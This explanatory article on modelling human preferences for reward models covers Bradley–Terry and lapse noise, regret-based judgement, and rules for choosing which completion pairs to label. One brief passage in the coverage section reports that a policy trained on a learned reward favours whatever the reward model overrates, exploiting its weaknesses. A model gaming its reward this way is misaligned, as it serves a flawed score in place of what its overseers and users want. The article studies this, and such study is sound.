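The three models are hard to tell apart when the completions are close in reward, but their error rates differ widely when one completion is far better. At a reward difference of 6, the expected error rate is about 1 in 400 with logistic noise, 1 in 2,100 with Gaussian noise and 1 in 19 with lapses.

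If a developer fits the plain logistic curve to people who do lapse, the fitted differences come out too small. The true difference of 1 between A and B would appear as 0.89, the difference of 2 between A and C as 1.68, and a difference of 5 as 2.82. The order stays the same, but a disastrous answer looks only moderately worse than a good one. Christiano and colleagues list the lapse term among the changes that helped in early experiments, though they assumed the 10% figure rather than estimating it. The usual loss for language models leaves the term out.

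### From labels to a reward model

The developer has the labels and needs the rewards, so the formula has to run backwards. The reward model is normally a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and completion instead of probabilities for the next token. Call this number $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. If $y_c$ is the chosen completion in a comparison and $y_r$ the rejected one, the *likelihood* is the probability that the formula gives to all $N$ labels together:

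$$L(\phi) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

Training looks for the parameters that make this as large as possible. In practice, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out step by step, developers take the logarithm, average it and change the sign, which gives a loss to minimise:

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

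If only the last layer is trained, the rest of the network turns each completion into a list of features (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two completions' feature lists.

Suppose people compare A with B a hundred times and prefer A in 73 cases. When the model is fitted, each label contributes a gradient to the reward difference (A's reward minus B's), equal in size to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. At a fitted probability of 0.73 for A, the 73 labels for A each contribute 0.27 towards a larger difference, and the 27 labels for B each contribute 0.73 towards a smaller one. These contributions cancel, so the fitted difference is log(73/27), or about 0.99.

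The logarithm penalises even a single confident mistake so heavily that the developer does best by predicting the true frequency. If the developer maximised the average probability of the labels instead, the best choice would be to give A a probability of 1, since that scores 0.73 on average and any lower probability scores less. The fitted difference in reward would then grow without limit.

Even the best fit has a loss of 0.58 in this example, because nobody can predict which of the hundred answers will favour B. A model that gives every label a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. The losses of reward models often lie in this narrow range, so small differences between them can matter more than they seem to.

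Since most datasets contain each pair only once, a network that could set every reward separately would push the rewards of the chosen and rejected completions apart without limit, because one label out of one is a 100% win rate. The network produces sensible probabilities because it has to treat similar completions alike, so its rewards for "correct but muddled" answers reflect their wins and losses across many prompts. Developers also limit how closely the network fits the labels. According to Lambert, they usually pass over the data only once. Christiano and colleagues instead penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

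The lapse term also limits the effect of a single bad label. If the network scores A above B by 10 but the label marks B as better, the loss for that comparison without the lapse term is about 10, and its gradient is near its maximum. With a 10% lapse rate, the loss is about 3 and the gradient is almost zero, because under the model the label is more likely to be a slip than a real preference for B.

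### What the labels leave undetermined

Adding 5 to all three rewards in the sky example doesn't change the differences between them, so the probabilities stay the same and we can't detect the shift from any number of labels. In the older notation, this means multiplying all the strengths by a constant. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) removes this ambiguity by requiring the strengths to sum to 1, which gives A 0.67, B 0.24 and C 0.09. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference answer. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

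People only compare completions to the same prompt, so the constant can be different for every prompt. If an answer about the sky scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 1, the labels give no basis for calling the first better.

This does little harm for single answers, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best, but it can be disastrous in tasks that vary in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is higher by 2 per step, the agent gains 1 for every step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length are the same under both rewards.

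The labels also don't determine the scale of the reward. A person with rewards 2, 1, 0 and $\beta = 1$ gives the same labels, on average, as a person with rewards 4, 2, 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, because the first cares half as much but judges twice as reliably. Most researchers therefore set $\beta$ to 1 and measure rewards in units of noise. Careless judges then produce smaller learned reward differences than careful judges with the same wishes. Later in training, developers weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

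*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives an example of what can depend on the scale. The paper does away with the reward as a separate idea and supposes that there is an ideal language model $\pi^*$, which people's choices reveal:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi^*(A)^\gamma}{\pi^*(A)^\gamma + \pi^*(B)^\gamma}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\gamma \log \pi^*$ as the reward. If $\gamma = 1$, the sky labels imply an ideal model that writes the clear answer 67% of the time, the muddled one 24% and the wrong one 9%. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the same labels imply 87%, 12% and 2%. Both values fit the data equally well, so somebody has to choose $\gamma$.

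The labels do determine the ratios between reward differences. In the sky example, we can infer from them that the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B, but only because people make errors. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A person who judges outcomes without error will always rank the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their labels whether the gamble is worth taking.

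With logistic noise, labels could in principle distinguish between large prizes of different sizes. A person would wrongly reject a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons and a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. But a developer would need a huge number of labels to detect the difference, and a lapse rate of even 0.1% would hide it. The estimated size of large differences therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, in the region where the logistic, Gaussian and lapse models disagree most.

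### When the answer is not a simple choice

A person may rank several completions instead of choosing between two. The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best completion, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For a ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ the probability is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

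In the sky example, the correct order A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73 × 1 = 0.49. With two completions, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If a person only picks the best of four completions, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, the probability of that choice is just the first factor. Lambert notes that two early open models, Starling 7B and 34B, used a reward model of this kind.

The more common approach is to split the ranking into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. The pairs depend on one another, because once a person has put A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. If the labels came from three independent comparisons, 13% of batches would contain a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), which is impossible in a ranking. The pairs also share errors, since a person who misreads and overrates one of nine completions may get several of its eight pairs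 wrong.

Ranking nine completions gives 36 pairs, but together they carry at most 18.5 bits of information, since only 362,880 orders are possible. Lambert explains that the InstructGPT team averaged the loss over all pairs from a prompt, so that a prompt with nine completions did not count six times as much as one with four.

Ties need a different extension, because the two Bradley–Terry probabilities always sum to 1. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, pulls the two rewards together but gives no probability for the tie itself. Statisticians have had proper models of ties for decades. In the one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a person declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold $\tau$:

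$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \tau), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \tau)$$

The tie takes whatever probability is left. Davidson's model of 1970 gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu \sqrt{w_A w_B}}{w_A + w_B + \nu \sqrt{w_A w_B}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ and $\nu$ are set so that two equally good completions tie a third of the time. A and B then tie in 27% of cases under Rao and Kupper's model and 31% under Davidson's, while A and C tie in 15% and 24% respectively. Davidson's model is convenient because A still beats B in exactly 73% of cases once ties are set aside.

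Allowing ties could be especially useful for the many sky pairs whose completions are of the same kind. A single "about the same" label is direct evidence that the rewards are close. Without that option, a developer needs many similar forced choices to tell that they are coin tosses.

Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts the five-point scale of the public model-comparison site LMArena, with a tie in the middle, with Anthropic's eight-point one. Most developers discard the grade, but Meta kept it for Llama 2, by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the loss:

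$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

If the chosen completion has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, $m$ might be 3. A current reward difference of 1 is then far too small, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.88, compared with 0.27 without $m$.

The expression is the same as Rao and Kupper's probability of a win, with a higher threshold for stronger preferences. But a full model of grades would also set an upper threshold for "slightly better", because a huge difference in reward should have earned a higher grade. The margin loss has no upper threshold. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing the gains from it diminish with scale.

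### Do people add up rewards or look for mistakes?

So far each completion has had one reward, but the clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people contain many steps. They assumed that a person adds up the rewards of the steps in each clip and compares the totals. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the second shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

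Their alternative is that people judge *regret*, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that perfect behaviour would earn from that point on. Suppose a van is ten steps from its destination and each step costs 1. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. After two steps in the right direction, the remaining cost is 8 and the regret is 0. After two in the wrong direction, the remaining cost is 12 and the regret is 4. The regret model puts regret with a minus sign where the logistic formula had the total reward, and so predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

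Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned a delivery game on a grid, in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step on ordinary road cost $1. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The advantage over most preference data is that the researchers had taught the participants the rewards, so they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair.

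On held-out preferences, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the standard model, which uses total reward, had 0.62, against 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, since the regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57% and the standard model about 54%. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

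The researchers also learned rewards from these preferences and computed the best behaviour under each. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the standard model when data was limited, and both always did with large amounts of data. The researchers had added a second round of pairs specifically to help the standard model, so the test was not biased against it. Without those pairs, the standard model did worse than random driving.

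The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The rule people use to choose also depends partly on their instructions and on what the screen shows. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar game and showed some participants either the total reward or the regret of each clip. Their choices moved towards whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the numbers had a similar effect. In a different game, participants trained to add up rewards still tended to do so, but those trained to calculate regret did not carry it over, perhaps because they were tired.

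The dispute makes no difference for ordinary chatbot comparisons. Both completions start from the same prompt, and if each counts as a single step that ends the task, the values at the start cancel and the values at the end are zero. The difference in regret is then the difference in reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) states the general condition, which is that outcomes are deterministic and both options start from the same point and end the task. The condition fails when people judge one turn of a longer conversation or part of an agent's work. For example, a clarifying question earns little reward by itself but leaves the conversation in a better position.

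### What the formula assumes

A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model to a set of labels takes on six assumptions.

1. One reward function describes all the judges. If half of them want a short explanation of the sky and half a thorough one, the model still fits a single set of rewards. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that pairwise labels are not enough to recover the different groups, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

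2. People's answers are stable over time. The reward of A must be the same on Monday morning as on Friday afternoon, and the same next year when the developer reuses the labels. Lambert holds that preferences in fact drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

3. The errors are independent. Misjudging A tells nothing about the error on B or about the same person's next comparison. This is doubtful for near-copies from one policy, since a person who misunderstands one of them will probably misunderstand the other.

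4. The chance of an error depends only on the reward difference. People should confuse A with B exactly as often as B with C, although a factual mistake and a muddled paragraph may not be equally easy to spot. Length and position on the screen should have no effect unless people actually value them. The assumption also rules out cycles, in which most choices favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

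5. There is one noise scale for all prompts, completions and judges. Thurstone had already worked out what happens otherwise, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). He imagined three specimens whose impressions vary by different amounts. One gap in quality is half as large again as the other, yet people notice both in 71% of comparisons. A model with one noise scale would call the gaps equal.

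6. The other completions on display have no effect on the odds between any two. Suppose a batch contains A and two nearly identical copies of B. The model keeps the odds of A over each copy at 2.72 to 1, so the probability that A comes first falls from 0.73 to 0.58. A real person who prefers a clear answer to a muddled one would hardly change their mind because the muddled one appears twice.

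## Which completions are worth comparing?

Once a developer has sampled completions, someone has to decide which ones people will compare. The usual method is to pair them at random. Many researchers think this wastes labels and have proposed rules for finding the pairs a reward model will learn most from. These rules select different pairs, partly because "learn most" can mean several things.

### What one label is worth

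The *Fisher information* of an observation measures how precisely it lets us estimate an unknown number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label provides $p(1-p)$ of information about the reward difference between two completions, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the first. After $n$ labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

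| Pair | $p$ | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different completions with equal rewards | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| A and B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 127 |
| A and C | 0.88 | 0.10 | 238 |

A label comparing A, the clear answer, with C, the wrong one, is less useful because its outcome is easier to predict. If people nearly always prefer A, another label will usually add little information.

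A pair also has to differ in content. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a more general formula, in which each pair contributes

$$p(1-p)\, g g^{\top}$$

to the information about the reward model's parameters. Here $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, so it measures how differently the two scores respond when the parameters change. Two muddled answers of kind B have the highest possible $p(1-p)$, but $g$ is zero, because any change to the reward of B affects both sides equally. The label therefore carries no information. The most useful pair on this account consists of two completions that are close in reward but unlike each other.

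Random pairing produces few such pairs. In the sky example, 46 of 100 random pairs contain two completions of the same kind, and only 18 compare an A with another kind. To estimate the difference between A and B with a standard error of 0.2, a developer would need about 850 random pairs, but only 127 if each pair consisted of one A and one B.

However, the pairs that are most informative in theory are also the ones that people judge least reliably. When $p$ is near 0.5, almost half of the labels favour the worse completion. To be fairly sure which completion is better, a developer needs the estimated difference to be about two standard errors from zero. This takes roughly 10 labels for A against C, 20 for A against B, and 1,600 for two completions whose rewards differ by 0.1. Choosing the worse completion in that last pair would lower the reward by only 0.1.

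The formula also treats errors as random. Suppose people share a bias towards longer answers that adds 0.3 to the reward they perceive. If C is the longer answer, this lowers A's win rate over C only from 0.88 to 0.85. But if the better of two completions is shorter and its reward is only 0.1 higher, most people will choose the worse one, and collecting more labels will not correct this.

### Seeking close contests

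The simplest active rule draws pairs with probability proportional to $p(1-p)$. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) begin with random pairs, then draw each new pair by this rule, estimating $p$ for every possible pair from the labels so far. With one completion of each kind in the sky example, the rule would assign 39% of labels to A against B, 39% to B against C and 21% to A against C. Roy and colleagues use it to find the best language model for a given prompt, so they compare models rather than several completions from one model.

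Comparisons can also be organised like a Swiss tournament, a chess format in which each round matches players with similar scores. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) adapted this format into a method called Swiss InfoGain. The first round is random. After each round, the software updates its estimates and pairs the items with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. It stops when no informative pairs remain.

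In a test on 100 simulated items with known values, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to recover the values better than Swiss InfoGain did, which means Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer comparisons.

No people or language models took part. The outcomes came from a formula much like the one behind the pairing rule, so the rule was bound to identify close contests fairly well. Unlike in ordinary preference collection, any two items could be compared, and each could appear in up to 50 comparisons. The result is therefore better evidence about ranking a fixed list, such as the models on a leaderboard, than about training a reward model.

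### Looking for disagreement between reward models

An estimate of $p = 0.5$ is ambiguous. It can mean that two completions are equally good, or that the reward model hasn't learned anything about them yet. Christiano and colleagues tried to separate these cases by training several reward models instead of one:

1. Draw a random sample of the existing labels, with replacement, for each reward model, and train each on its own sample.
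2. Take a large number of candidate pairs and have every reward model predict the winner of each.
3. Send people the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Suppose four reward models give A's chance of beating B as 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and all four give 0.55 for another pair. The average is 0.55 for both pairs, but the models disagree only on the first, and new labels could settle that disagreement.

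Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation and found that it impaired performance on some tasks. They wrote that queries would ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information they provide.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. Training a hundred full reward models would take too much computation, so they attached 100 small networks to one large network, adding less than 5% to its parameters. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 completions, which form 120 pairs, and the software picks the pair whose predicted $p$ varies most across the 100 networks.

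One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." So the rule avoids pairs of the same kind without anyone defining the kinds.

Another common approach puts a confidence interval around each reward difference and picks the pair with the widest interval. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this can be the wrong target. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The first interval is wider, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second runs from −0.6 to 1.0, so either completion might be better. Their rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

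$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the developer asks about the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than always choosing the widest interval. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated comparisons, one a near-tie with a difference of $\epsilon$ and the rest with a difference of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing the widest interval takes $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right, while their rule takes $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200. But every pair is equally important in the theorem, and half of those 200 labels go to the pair where a mistake matters least. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

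### Strong rivals or large gaps?

*Double Thompson sampling* concentrates comparisons on the completions most likely to be the best. The software draws a reward function at random from those that fit the labels so far and picks the completion that this function ranks first. It then draws a second function and uses it in the same way to pick the completion to compare with the first. At the start, the functions drawn differ widely, so almost any completion can be chosen. As labels accumulate, the comparisons narrow to a few strong candidates.

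In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested a variant on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They chose the first completion by Thompson sampling. A setting $\alpha$ determined whether the second was another strong completion ($\alpha = 1$) or the one whose comparison with the first had the most uncertain outcome ($\alpha = 0$). To get the range of plausible reward functions with little computation, they estimated uncertainty only in the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters.

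With 1,400 labels, the reward model predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly at the best setting of $\alpha$, against 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. Another reward model, PairRM, supplied the labels in place of people. The model trained on random pairs did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. The best value of $\alpha$ also changed from 0.5 to 1, so a developer would not have known in advance which to use.

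A much larger comparison, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models and used different rules to choose which two to compare. A large language model replaced the human judge and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average won.

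The researchers then used each set of labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the chosen completion relative to the rejected one, without using a reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
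|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest interval | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Reversed: one draw's best against another draw's worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a 32-billion-parameter model against a 0.6-billion one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The rules that select pairs with large gaps did best overall, although their pairs have the lowest $p(1-p)$. In the sky example, they would compare A with C. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, as intended, but then paired them with each other, and the fine-tuned model learned less than it did from random pairs.

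Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a label is more likely to be right when the gap is large. DPO probably adds to the effect. A reward model uses a label as evidence about a score, but DPO also uses the two texts as examples of what to write and what to avoid. If the texts are almost equally good, the model learns little from them even when the label is right.

The reversed rule's advantage is less general than it looks from the averages. More than half of its lead over random pairs in fine-tuning came from one of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2. Random pairs did much better when the researchers replaced DPO with two related methods, but only with large datasets. The fixed pairing of a large and a small model, which needs no judge, gave the best fine-tuned model and by far the worst reward model.

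The source of the candidates also matters. Thirty models of very different abilities will usually produce completions with a large gap in quality. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled all candidates from the policy in training, as most developers try to do. They kept the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then chose the pairs with the largest predicted gap. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with labels from several reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

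The rule gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped mainly with the fragile Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some random-pair runs. In one setting, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but held steady under the rule. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so another might work, but their result shows that choosing the widest gap is of little use when all the candidates are similar.

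### Mixing the current and the reference policy

Instead of choosing among finished completions, a developer can change how the software samples them. Feng and colleagues do this with *PILAF*, short for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback. It uses the current policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which training started. From these it builds an optimistic policy, which goes further in the direction that training has taken, and a cautious one, which goes part of the way back:

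$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi \left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, not the rationality parameter. For half the prompts, both completions come from $\pi$ as usual. For the other half, one comes from $\pi^{+}$ and one from $\pi^{-}$. The software combines the logits of the two models to apply the formulas token by token.

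Suppose training has raised A's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, lowered C's from 0.3 to 0.1 and left B's at 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimistic policy generates A with probability 0.33 and the cautious one with probability 0.27. The shift is small here, but it can be much larger for long completions, because the per-token probability ratios multiply over hundreds of tokens.

PILAF does this because the logistic curve flattens when rewards are far apart, so training on labels responds too weakly to large differences. It compensates by sampling pairs with large differences more often. The definitions imply that the exact version multiplies the usual frequency of each pair by a factor proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the preference probability predicted by the current policy. Roy and colleagues use the reverse weighting. Feng and colleagues prove that, with PILAF's sampling, each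 training step also moves the policy, to a first approximation, in the direction that most increases the true reward minus the penalty.

A simplified version of PILAF was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained with DPO in rounds. It reached the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training, and so with about 40% fewer labels. Its final average reward was −9.80, against −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and its model stayed closer to the reference policy (a KL divergence of 25 against 35). With new labels collected at every training step, PILAF and ordinary sampling ended with nearly the same reward, but PILAF again stayed closer to the reference.

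Skywork, a reward model, supplied all the labels and also measured the final rewards, so the experiment shows that PILAF needs fewer pairs with one consistent judge, but not yet with a group of people. Each PILAF pair also takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate, so using 40% fewer pairs reduces the computation for generation by only 10%, which is a smaller reduction than for training. PILAF has no effect in the first round of labelling, when the current and reference policies are identical, so Feng and colleagues began their comparison in the second round.

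### Coverage

A developer can choose pairs well and still learn little about the completions that the trained model will produce. *Coverage* is the extent to which the sampling distribution includes those completions. Training normally aims for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty for departing from it. In the sky example with $\eta = 2$, the base model's probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.54 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.03 for C. Pairs of an A and a B make up 12% of the base model's random pairs but 47% of the trained model's. The labels mostly concern the choice between B and C, and the trained model mostly faces the choice between A and B.

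With real completions, training may also lead the model to produce text unlike any that people judged, as Ziegler and colleagues feared. When this happens, training favours whatever the reward model overrates. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Asghari and colleagues measured the gain on a larger scale, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 prompts. They compared four procedures:

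- *Offline*: collect all labels on completions from the base model, then train.
- *Periodic*: retrain after every 25,600 labels and sample the next completions from the new policy.
- *Online*: update the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.
- *Online with selection*: do the same, but choose each pair by the disagreement of the 100 small networks.

All three alternatives did much better than offline collection. Online collection with selection did best and needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline collection with 200,000. Part of this tenfold saving comes from fresh samples and part from choosing among them. The researchers also added a small positive constant to each training signal to prevent a sudden collapse seen in earlier online methods. They project a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, but this extends two fitted curves far beyond the data.

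The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The reward model is much larger than the models in training, so its preferences, like those of humans, are probably too complex for them to copy easily. But its noise is idealised. It computes a reward for each completion and draws the winner using the Bradley–Terry formula, so every label reflects the same reward function and every error is independent. The same reward model also scored the results. Human labellers who tire, disagree or share a bias could reduce the saving, especially on close pairs.

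Tests on existing preference datasets also support active selection. Zhao and Jun report that their rules made better use of labels than earlier methods, and Roy and colleagues found the best language models with significantly fewer comparisons than uniform sampling needed. In the other language-model experiments described here, a model replaced the human judges. Only Christiano and colleagues had people label the chosen pairs during training, and those people compared video clips, not text. The evidence that a selection rule saves human labels is therefore stronger for stored data than for labels collected during language-model training.

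### When deliberate exploration is unnecessary

On-policy collection can also narrow the range of completions too early. Suppose A is better than B, but the dataset contains only three comparisons between them. B wins most of them 18% of the time by chance. The policy then generates fewer As, so fewer comparisons arise that could correct the mistake. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that a policy can abandon valuable kinds of answer in this way, and proposes a bonus for completions that remain highly uncertain given the past data.

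Kang gives reasons to think such bonuses are often unnecessary. He studies "greedy" collection, in which the developer fits a reward model, trains the policy on it with the usual penalty, samples the next pairs from that policy and repeats. This procedure does not target uncertainty, but the penalty is always measured against the base model, so the policy can still generate every answer that the base model can. If the average reward is set to zero and no fitted reward exceeds $B$ in size, the probability of a completion can change by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta B}$. In the sky example, with $\eta = 2$ and $B = 1.2$, that factor is about 120. Even after the worst possible run of labels, roughly one pair in 600 would still contain an A.

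Kang studies how much reward a developer loses by always using the completion the reward model ranks first. He proves that with greedy collection, the expected total loss over all rounds stays below a fixed limit however long collection continues. If all the pairs come from the base model, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. These results are more optimistic than earlier ones because identifying the best completion is easier than learning the right probability for every completion.

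In his simulation, with six possible answers and labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss fell almost to zero well before the hundredth comparison. He had searched 47 randomly generated problems to find one in which the best answer always led by at least 0.2. With a smaller lead, the reward model would need more labels to find the winner, though a mistake would also matter less.

The proofs assume that some reward function available to the model is exactly right and that the best completion is always better than the second best by a clear margin. The limits can also be very large, because they depend on powers of $e^{2\eta B}$. If $B$ were 5 instead of 1.2, this factor would be nearly 500 million, and a completion could almost never be sampled even though its probability stayed above zero.

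Greedy collection should be enough when the base model already gives good answers fairly often and people can tell them apart from the rest. The sky example meets both conditions. The example of a religious reply to a grieving user fails the first if the base model almost never writes one. A rule that only chooses among the model's samples would then rarely have such a reply to choose.

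## Do people give the same answer twice, and do they agree with each other?

Every method of choosing pairs relies on people being able to tell the better completion from the worse one. Researchers check this by collecting more than one label for the same comparison. The *agreement rate* is how often two people give the same label, and *repeat agreement* is how often one person gives the same label when shown the comparison again.

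How often people repeat their own answers can differ widely from how often they agree with each other, because people may disagree without anyone making a mistake. If half the judges always want a short explanation of the sky and half always want a long one, each judge gives the same answer every time, but two judges picked at random agree only half the time.

### What the standard model predicts

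The Bradley–Terry model assumes one reward function for everybody, so it makes the same prediction for both measures. If people prefer the first completion with probability $p$, two independent answers match when both favour the first or both favour the second:

$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the sky example, people prefer the clear answer A to the muddled answer B with probability 0.73, so two labels of this pair match 61% of the time. Labels match 79% of the time when A is compared with the wrong answer C, and 50% of the time when both completions are of the same kind.

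The formula also works backwards. If $a$ is the observed rate of matching,

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

A rate of 68% gives $p = 0.80$, so a person picks the more popular completion four times out of five. The reward difference is then 1.39, somewhat more than the difference of 1 between A and B.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 36 of 100 pairs are obvious and the other 64 are coin tosses. The obvious pairs give 36 matches and the coin tosses give 32, so the matching rate is again 68%, but the average $p$ is now 0.68. In general, the matching rate is one half plus twice the average of $(p - 0.5)^2$, so a rate of 68% is compatible with any average $p$ from 0.68 to 0.80.

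Real pairs differ in difficulty. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four human preferences per pair. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task categories. In the sky example, judges who agree 79% of the time on A against C would agree only 57% of the time on randomly drawn pairs, because nearly half of those pairs contain two completions of the same kind. Low agreement can therefore result from which pairs the judges were shown.

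### The same person, asked again

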